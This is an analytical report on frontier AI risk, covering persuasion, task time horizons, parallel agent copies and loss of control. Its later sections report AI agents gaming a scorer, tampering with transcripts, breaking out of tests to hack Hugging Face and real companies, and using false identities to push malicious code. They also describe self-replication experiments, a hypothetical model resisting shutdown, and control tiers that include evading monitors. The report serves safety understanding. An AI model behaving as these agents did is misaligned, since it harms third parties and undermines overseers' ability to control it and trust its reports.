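OpenAI and Google DeepMind have drawn different conclusions from much the same facts. After OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, it said it would handle the risk through its Model Spec, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. In that framework, OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release is better suited to problems such as influence operations than testing it before release.

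Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a critical level for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably lead to additional severe harm compared with a world without generative AI. Before releasing such a model, Google requires a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Like OpenAI, Google thinks this harm would develop fairly slowly and that society could defend itself. Google treats this as a reason to avoid very expensive security for the model's weights, while OpenAI tracks only harms that would be immediate or beyond repair.

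The companies also disagree about how useful tests before release can be. An unnamed safety researcher told Fortune that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and that OpenAI could reasonably deal with malicious uses through its terms of service. Oren Etzioni, the founder of a group that fights AI-manipulated content, called the downgrade a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. Google DeepMind's large study shows that developers can at least run such tests, but King (2026) notes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour.

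Regulators have given developers a reason to keep working on the problem of manipulation. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and its AI Act bans certain manipulative practices that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues use a broader standard, under which manipulation wrongs a person even if it fails.

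Testing models before release seems worthwhile, because OpenAI's preferred monitoring works only on models that run on a developer's own servers. But a threshold that covers only the most advanced models would also miss some persuasive ones. The small Llama model would probably never come near a developer's critical level in any other capability, yet anyone could train it to persuade.

### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

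GPT-8 might be only slightly more persuasive than the models in these experiments, because its readers would have the same limits. It could write ten thousand words in a second, but nobody could read them that fast. In the 2026 experiments, each doubling of the number of claims increased persuasion by about the same number of points, and most people would lose patience after a few more doublings.

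Competing messages should also limit the effect. In the policy experiments, nobody argued the other side during the conversation, but in a real election the opposing party would have its own GPT-8. Settled beliefs are harder to change, too. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election in which six minutes with a chatbot moved opposing voters by about 2.3 to 4 points out of 100, well below the shift of nearly 13 points on British policies. The studies differ in other ways, but the smaller shift may partly be explained by how much most Americans had already heard about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

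These limits apply much less to targeted requests. The technician has no settled belief about whether the caller is a colleague, and nobody else is trying to convince the technician that the caller is not.

A long personal relationship with a model could weaken all three limits on changing opinions. Someone who talks to the same assistant every evening willingly gives it her attention. If she asks it what to make of the news, competing messages reach her partly through the model. It also has years to change a settled belief in small steps. Suppose their conversations move her opinion by one point a week and 5% of the accumulated shift fades each week. The total would level off at 20 points (1 ÷ 0.05), more than the average shift from a single conversation in any of the 2026 experiments.

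That calculation assumes that the fiftieth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which nobody has shown. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research, and note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. The small benefit from personalisation in the 2025 study is evidence against the relationship argument, but those models had only a short statement of the person's views and a few demographic facts, while a year of private conversations would reveal far more. A convincing test would randomly assign people to assistants with different slants for at least six months and measure their views long after they stopped using the assistants.

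A user's relationship with a model could also make targeted requests more likely to succeed. A finance director whose AI assistant has drafted her emails reliably for two years may approve a payment because the assistant recommends it, even without a clever argument.

Whoever controls a widely used assistant would already have the audience that a campaign has to find. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could decide which positions their models will argue for, even if every customer had equal access. A slight bias in the answers given to 200 million regular users could matter more than a brilliant argument that few people read. OpenAI's preferred safeguard, monitoring by the developer, would help little if the developer had ordered the bias.

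## Long tasks, many copies and speed

An assistant with 200 million users consists of many identical copies of one model running at once. Even with fixed weights, GPT-8 could do far more if its operators let each copy work for longer, started more copies or used faster hardware.

### Measuring the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how much a model can do on its own by the length of the tasks it can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This time indicates how hard the tasks are, not how long the model spends on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

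To estimate a horizon, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives an agent six separate attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. If *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

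P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half.

METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes but its 80% horizon at only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two numbers imply a β of about 0.8, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%. On the same curve, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, so the half-minute figure only illustrates how slowly the curve falls.

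A steady risk of error explains part of the gap. If GPT-5 had the same chance of failing the task in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32), or 44 minutes. The rest probably comes from differences between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the remainder. An 80% success rate therefore requires tasks short enough that few are beyond the model's ability.

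### The newest readings

In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR had too few long tasks to be more precise, and it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest.

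GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Leaving out the cheating attempts gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

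METR has since added much longer tasks. The newest results are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is rough because most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

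A week of work on METR's tasks also differs from an ordinary working week. The tasks are mostly self-contained and have clear instructions, and the people METR times have no prior knowledge of the project. Someone who already knows the code would often be much faster. *How to game the METR plot* also objects that developers deliberately train models on cybersecurity and machine-learning problems like METR's. If so, progress on those tasks may exaggerate progress elsewhere.

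### The same models on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, the agents' success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A curve like METR's, fitted to these figures, puts the 50% horizon at just under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October, still far short of a week. This estimate is crude because it uses only two points for each month.

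The gap is also large at 80% success. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than those estimates would predict.

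The October figures do not measure the models alone, since staff may have given agents harder work as the agents improved. But tests outside the labs also suggest that METR's tasks are unusually favourable to the models. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a test of long tasks in 11 fields, each with an eight-hour limit. The Turkish news report Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) puts the best score at 12%, for Claude Opus 5.5, although safety filters lowered its result and GPT-6 Astra's. Every model scored zero in law. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) describes a trial of six models on Epoch AI's own work, in which none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

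Much of what models still lack seems to be judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving here too, since METR placed Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model from a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are too few tasks that test judgement to show how fast models are improving at them.

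The relevant time horizon for GPT-8 depends on the harm. Breaking into a server is fairly similar to METR's tasks, because the agent can tell at once whether it has succeeded. A secret weapons project would involve months of ambiguous decisions, so OpenAI's and Google's figures are probably the better guide.

### Where the trend would lead by 2028

According to the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Dror Poleg's chart of METR's later results gives a doubling time of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days, or just over four months, since 2023. Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update. Reasonable doubling times are therefore four months for a fast case and seven months for a slow one.

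The table projects three starting points two years forward, on the assumptions that the doubling time stays constant, the starting points are accurate and a working week has 40 hours.

| Measure | Autumn 2026 | Autumn 2028, doubling every four months | Autumn 2028, doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | 40 hours | 2,560 hours (64 weeks) | 430 hours (11 weeks) |
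| OpenAI's research tasks, 50% success | a little over 2 hours | about 150 hours (4 weeks) | about 25 hours (3 days) |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 80% success, with Naam's adjustment | 16 minutes | 17 hours | 3 hours |

The estimates for 2028 run from three hours to more than a year. The choice of tasks and success rate matters more than the doubling time, which accounts for only a sixfold difference. Forecasters have also been too cautious before. A METR researcher made predictions for 2026 on 14 January and wrote a month later, in *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, that those on software engineering already felt much too conservative.

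Part of the recent speed may come from models helping to build better models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the researchers concluded that progress there, measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased research spending explains much of the acceleration.

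If METR is right, a world where no model could help with AI research would be closer to the seven-month column. But the hypothesis rules out only GPT-8 improving itself. Earlier models could have helped people build it, so the four-month column remains possible.

### Small errors over many steps

Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete it 90% of the time. The two agents would look almost the same on a short test.

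Cutting an agent's error rate per step to a tenth lets it do a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success. If it got each step right 99.9% of the time, it would finish a 1,000-step task 37% of the time. This is one way a modest improvement in a model could greatly increase its time horizon.

Agents can often fix their mistakes, which makes them more reliable. If an agent makes an error in one step out of a hundred but notices and fixes nine errors in ten, its effective reliability is 99.9% per step. An agent writing software can run the program and see it crash, but an agent planning a long political campaign may not find out for months that its second decision was bad, so it has much less opportunity to correct itself.

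### When repeated attempts help

Someone can also compensate for a model's unreliability by running several copies and keeping the best result. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97).

However, identical copies have the same weights and therefore the same gaps in knowledge, so when one fails at a problem, the others often will too. A cautious defender may also notice a failed attack and block the next one. The following invented cases all begin with a 30% chance of success on the first attempt.

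| What happens over ten attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| The attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures | 97% |
| Each failure has an even chance of alerting the defender, who then stops the attack | 46% |
| Every failure alerts the defender, who then stops the attack | 30% |
| The copies always succeed against 30% of targets and always fail against the rest | 30% |

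In METR's tests on tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks. More attempts could therefore raise the share it solves to only about two thirds, and it would need a different approach to solve the rest. If attempts were independent, a 50% success rate would imply a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

An attacker can reduce the overlap by giving the copies different instructions or by mixing in other companies' models. The overlap also matters much less to an attacker who doesn't care which attacks succeed. If the copies attack a thousand hospitals with a 30% success rate, 300 attacks succeed on average, whether each outcome is random or depends on how weak the hospital's defenses are.

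Repeated attempts also require a way to recognise success. A hacker knows when a password works, but someone with ten designs for a chemical agent has to test them to find out which work, and that takes equipment, time and a willingness to handle the agents.

### Work that copies can share

Copies are most useful when the work splits into separate pieces. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a model that can only handle short tasks could manage all of them. Copies help less with debugging a complex system, because each repair may expose a new fault that no copy could have worked on earlier.

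Suppose a project takes one agent 1,000 days and 100 of those days consist of steps that must happen in order. Dividing the other 900 days among 900 copies reduces the project to 101 days. A million copies would still need just over 100. After that the only way to finish sooner is to make each copy faster, and a fivefold increase in speed would bring the project down to about 20 days.

Agents already work in parallel at OpenAI. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says that agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5. That equals about two agents running round the clock for each researcher. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth at least 16.

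Agents are also fairly cheap to hire. *GPT-6 Astra* (Latent.Space, 2026), an enthusiastic review by early users, puts the price of an agent at under $6 an hour. At $6, running a thousand agents nonstop for a week would cost about $1 million. A successful criminal gang could afford that, though the developer's safeguards might stop it from using the agents.

### Steinhardt's forecast of GPT2030

In 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt estimated how large such a workforce might become. He imagined a language model from 2030, which he called GPT2030, and projected its abilities by extending past rates of progress and adjusting for likely obstacles.

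The estimate is based on the ratio of the computing used to train a model to the computing used to run it. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, and producing one token with it takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹, so the computing used for training could produce about 900 billion tokens. Steinhardt assumed that people think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. At that rate, 900 billion tokens equal about 3,400 years of thinking.

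Steinhardt expected the training run for GPT2030 to be about 33,000 times larger. Developers get the best results by dividing extra computing evenly between a bigger model and more training text, so the computing needed for each token would grow only by the square root of 33,000, about 180. The ratio of training computing to computing per token would grow by the same factor. He multiplied by another four because GPT-3 was too large for its computing budget, which gave 2.5 million years. He then lowered the estimate to 1.8 million, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million, partly because developers might run short of text.

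Steinhardt also expected GPT2030 to work at five times human speed, so that 1.8 million copies could each do a year's work in 2.4 months. He thought developers could raise this to 125 times by spreading each copy over many chips, at five times the cost per operation. A fifth as many copies could then each do a year's work in three days.

The figure of 2.4 months looks too optimistic if the developer has only the chips it used for training. Steinhardt assumed elsewhere that training would take up to 1.2 years. If it took that long, the same chips would need 1.2 years to do 1.8 million years of work, and finishing in 2.4 months would take six times as many chips. His alternative calculation gives 1.5 million copies working at ordinary human speed, still more than the number of people almost any organisation employs.

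A thief who stole GPT-8's weights would get none of those chips. The ratio gives the number of copies the developer could run, but a group with twenty machines could run only as many as fit on them.

Steinhardt estimated that a model could gain 2,500 years of learning in a day. A million copies learning for a day would accumulate a million days of experience, and he assumed that the developer would combine it all into one set of weights. This is continual retraining, so the estimate does not apply to a fixed GPT-8.

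### How the forecast has fared

Several of Steinhardt's predictions for 2030 had come true, or nearly so, by the end of 2026. He expected GPT2030 to beat most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and has helped solve long-standing open problems. FrontierMath checks answers rather than proofs, so it doesn't quite test his prediction. He also expected superhuman hacking, and Astra's results are close to that on exploits but much weaker on evasion.

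He seems to have been about right on speed. METR's estimate of "several times faster" is compatible with his factor of five, and models are still getting faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and did better. His figure of 1.8 million years is harder to check because it depends on how much computing a developer uses for training and for each token.

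In 2023, Steinhardt wrote that models got stuck after a few thousand tokens, and he guessed that GPT2030 would manage several days' worth of human work before it needed help. That guess was too cautious for METR's tasks, on which models have reached that level about four years early. Latent.Space also claims that one Astra agent stays coherent over billions of tokens. On OpenAI's real research tasks, however, his guess still looks ambitious.

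He named three limits on such a workforce: uneven skills, the cost of experiments and the need for human direction.

Uneven skills are still a serious limit. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25% of attempts to write code for running finished models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, finds that Astra set a record in maths but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software. Copies of a model share its weaknesses, so adding a thousand more does not make up for those weaknesses as hiring a thousand different people might.

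The time experiments take has changed least. A million copies of a model can propose a million experiments in an afternoon, but cells still grow at their usual speed. The slowness of experiments therefore protects people far better against new weapons than against cyberattacks.

The need for human direction has weakened most, though it has not disappeared. OpenAI's researchers say that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people. They still consider themselves better than the models at choosing what to try, though one of them doubted that this advantage would last long.

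Agents that can work longer without being checked also make it practical to run more copies. If a supervisor can check 20 pieces of work a day and each agent finishes one every hour, the supervisor cannot keep up with even one agent running round the clock. If each agent works for a week before it needs checking, the same person can supervise 140. A criminal willing to let most attempts fail could check even less often.

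## Acting outside human control

An agent that works for a week between checks could spend that week doing things its operator never asked for. Usually the worst result is a botched job. The danger is much greater if people who discover the problem can't reliably stop the agent.

### What loss of control would take

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A United Nations scientific panel used nearly the same definition in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI's definition also covers conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, so it would include an agent that stole money, even if the agent then stopped when told to.

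A single unauthorised act is less serious. In October 2026, three US agencies introduced the term "control incident" for a significant act by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or its oversight without direction from an operator or attacker. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, argues that developers and governments should also report near misses in a common format.

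Suppose a retailer runs an open-weight GPT-8 on its own servers and tells it to raise sales. The model starts copying competitors' customer lists without authorisation. It opens an account with a cloud company, pays with the retailer's money and starts a second copy of itself there. When the retailer switches off the original, the copy restarts it, and the model leaves all of this out of its weekly report to the retailer. The model has pursued an unauthorised course, obtained money and computers, copied itself, resisted shutdown and concealed what it did, all without any change to its weights.

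OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework treats "autonomous replication and adaptation" separately from self-improvement. The term covers a model's ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, whether on instruction or on its own initiative. OpenAI studies this ability, along with long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards, but tracks it less closely than cyber skill because the company considers the threat models immature.

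A model could also be out of control without having all of these abilities. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into a system, breaking out of containment, escaping fully and infiltrating an organisation as an insider. AI agents have already broken in and broken out, while full escape and infiltration remain hypothetical. An insider would not need to copy itself to other computers, because its developer would already be supplying the ones it runs on.

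### OpenAI's three tiers

OpenAI's tiers for loss of control combine skill at ordinary work with skill at avoiding oversight.

| Tier | Ordinary work | Avoiding oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but falls short of expert humans | Shows basic awareness of its situation when testers draw it out, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained work | Can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including monitors that read its reasoning |
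| 3 | Beats the most expert people at most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion; can acquire resources against active countermeasures |

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the risks of self-improvement. It names self-improvement as one possible source of loss of control, but no tier requires it, so a GPT-8 with fixed weights could reach Tier 3. The model could also be far better at ordinary work than at evasion, and people would then have a good chance of catching it.

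The Preparedness Framework warns that a model with both cyber skill and long-range autonomy might get past its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs, or past the systems that monitor it. OpenAI says this could compromise its ability to track and mitigate all other risks. For example, testers could not trust a biology score if the model could tamper with the computer that records it. A model can also spoil a test by recognising it or by underperforming on purpose, but altered records could mislead even a tester who had ruled out both.

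### Can a model copy itself?

AISI divides self-replication into component tasks and tests them separately in simplified settings. The best models' success rate on these tasks rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025, though AISI cautioned that this did not mean they could replicate under real conditions. The chance of failure also grows with the number of steps, so a model with a 60% chance of completing each of five independent steps would complete all five only 8% of the time.

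Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes newer tests by Palisade Research in which agents hacked vulnerable machines, copied their own weights onto them, and started working replicas that could continue the attack. Experts told Live Science they worried more about criminals using agents to automate known techniques than about a model doing this on its own.

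Anthropic's Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied self-replication on cheap devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. A model with only 9 billion weights got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process, though the test network was simplified and lacked some security measures (The Korea Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*, 2026). Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

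Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, called this an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, also considers the threat less novel than it seems. Criminals have run botnets, networks of hijacked devices, since the early days of the internet. Unlike earlier botnets, an AI replicator could work out how to use a device that nobody had programmed it to use.

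Whether such a replicator spreads depends on how quickly people remove it. If each infected device infected another every four days and none were cleaned, 100 devices would become about 3.3 million in 60 days (100 × 2¹⁵). But if owners or internet providers cleaned each device after three days, it would infect fewer than one other on average, and the replicator would die out. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, which is slow for malicious software, but many owners of infected TV boxes would never notice.

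GPT-8 would presumably be far too large to run on a TV box. It would need data-centre chips, and Anthropic's experiments did not show a model spreading through those. METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication considered how a population of escaped models might earn or steal money, acquire chips and hide them from the authorities, and found no decisive barrier. Running a thousand copies would still cost about $1 million a week at the agent price given earlier, and each purchase or theft could expose them.

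The replication experiments measure capability, because they gave agents the goal of copying themselves. The events of summer 2026 are much more useful as evidence of what agents do when nobody sets such a goal.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One was a technical report by OpenAI, and the other was *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR with Redwood Research, both safety organisations.

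OpenAI traces the behaviour to 8 May, when it unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task. The agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files but had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages, failed, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to reach the internet.

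Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several chances to stop this but missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought down the server, and investigators found that someone had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

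The test was ExploitGym, which gives each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to break in and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw does not allow a break-in. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started a new board. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test had joined by 13 July, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. METR found that they divided up the work, with one agent handing out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others recruited agents with little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks but would help the group. METR thinks the group achieved things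 that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The next morning it found a weakness in Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped their other work to exploit it. About 700 took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 already established on the board. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They eventually ran commands on 41 machines and copied four private code repositories.

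Activity fell on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at the same time for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably been involved only on 20 July, after another alarm.

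That alarm came from another break-in at OpenAI itself. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, found keys that earlier agents had left on the package server. They used the keys to regain administrator access and then took control of a group of OpenAI's cloud servers. Access gained by one agent may therefore remain available to later agents after its run ends.

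### What the agents were after

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. Their chains of thought, the text a model writes to itself as it works, show that they did not submit them because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on the check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

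OpenAI reports a somewhat different motive, that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR's explanation fits the details better, because many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution to steal. Under either explanation, the agents were trying to get a passing score.

The agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. METR found that they joined anyway because they expected the board's research to be useful and were generally inclined to help one another. At least one agent identified the activity as malicious and decided to stay out, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

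OpenAI's training had encouraged some of this behaviour. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that such unauthorised probing became more common over one of the model's training runs.

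The incident therefore shows that the agents could carry out long, coordinated attacks and had learned to treat boundaries as obstacles. They would not have reached Hugging Face if containment had worked. OpenAI had given them a shared server when they should have been isolated, and it resumed testing without understanding how they had been using it. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

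### How well did they hide?

Much of the agents' work was concealment. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents it studied were interested in altering their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. All the false entries it found were small experiments that were easy to spot. The agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, and METR saw no reasoning about fooling people this way.

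OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI supplied, unless OpenAI means a different set of records. METR also warns that it could have missed more skilful tampering.

The July agents apparently made no effort to disguise their chains of thought, which is how investigators learned so much about their motives. A Tier 2 model would be able to evade that kind of monitoring. The agents showed no sign of this ability, but they did not seem to try, so the incident is little evidence either way.

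METR's investigation had other limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, could not query the main model, and covered almost nothing outside 7 to 13 July. They had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure.

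### Other agents that went too far

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reviewed its own cyber tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had compromised systems at three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude hacked three real-life companies during security capabilities test* reports six problem runs out of 141,006. Two of the organisations had not known about the intrusions, and Anthropic could not reach the third.

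The models were skilled enough to break into real companies while pursuing an exercise, but a flaw in the test environment also contributed, because it let them reach the internet. The low rate is only partly reassuring about how likely the models are to do this when they can, since most runs may never have given them the opportunity.

AISI found a much higher rate in July. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that AISI gave agents powered by Anthropic and OpenAI models a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or online projects. In the most serious case, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created false identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused,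 and AISI found no resulting harm.

The main finding is about what the agents tended to do. The 8% is not a failure rate for products on sale, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. Containment failed in that the agents could act on real targets, though they did not have to break out of anything to do so. Their capability was limited enough for one careful person to stop the worst attempt.

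To test whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its targets were part of the exercise, AISI gave it a summary of its work so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In some cases the model agreed that attacking would be harmful and then attacked. It often justified its attacks by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one.

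AISI calls this motivated reasoning, and found it more often in Mythos 5 than in Anthropic's less capable models. A warning in the instructions may be a weak safeguard, because the model can reason its way around it. Anthropic replied that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but agreed that the underlying problem might not be limited to cyber tests.

AISI later built a full simulation in which an agent could attack software outside its task without affecting anyone. The attack was again a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people will install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. Nobody had asked either model to attack the software, and OpenAI's cyber filters were off.

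Astra, the newer model, completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol, but its propensity to attack may not have been much higher. Completing an attack also takes skill, and Astra is a much better hacker. If both models started an attack in 40% of runs, for example, Astra would reach its 29.2% rate by finishing 73% of those attacks, and Sol would reach its 6.3% rate by finishing about 16%. The danger would have grown even if only skill had increased. The attacks were contained this time because AISI had made every target artificial.

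### A faulty test or a pattern?

The mildest interpretation is that the test setups were at fault. Most of the incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, where developers and evaluators remove safeguards to see everything a model can do. OpenAI's test also included impossible tasks, and some agents had far more time to reason than customers' agents get. The known damage fell far short of OpenAI's definitions of severe harm.

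OpenAI also has some evidence that it knows how to fix the problem. It created a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's coding product could reduce the rate to less than 1% of what it was in the research setting. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI checked.

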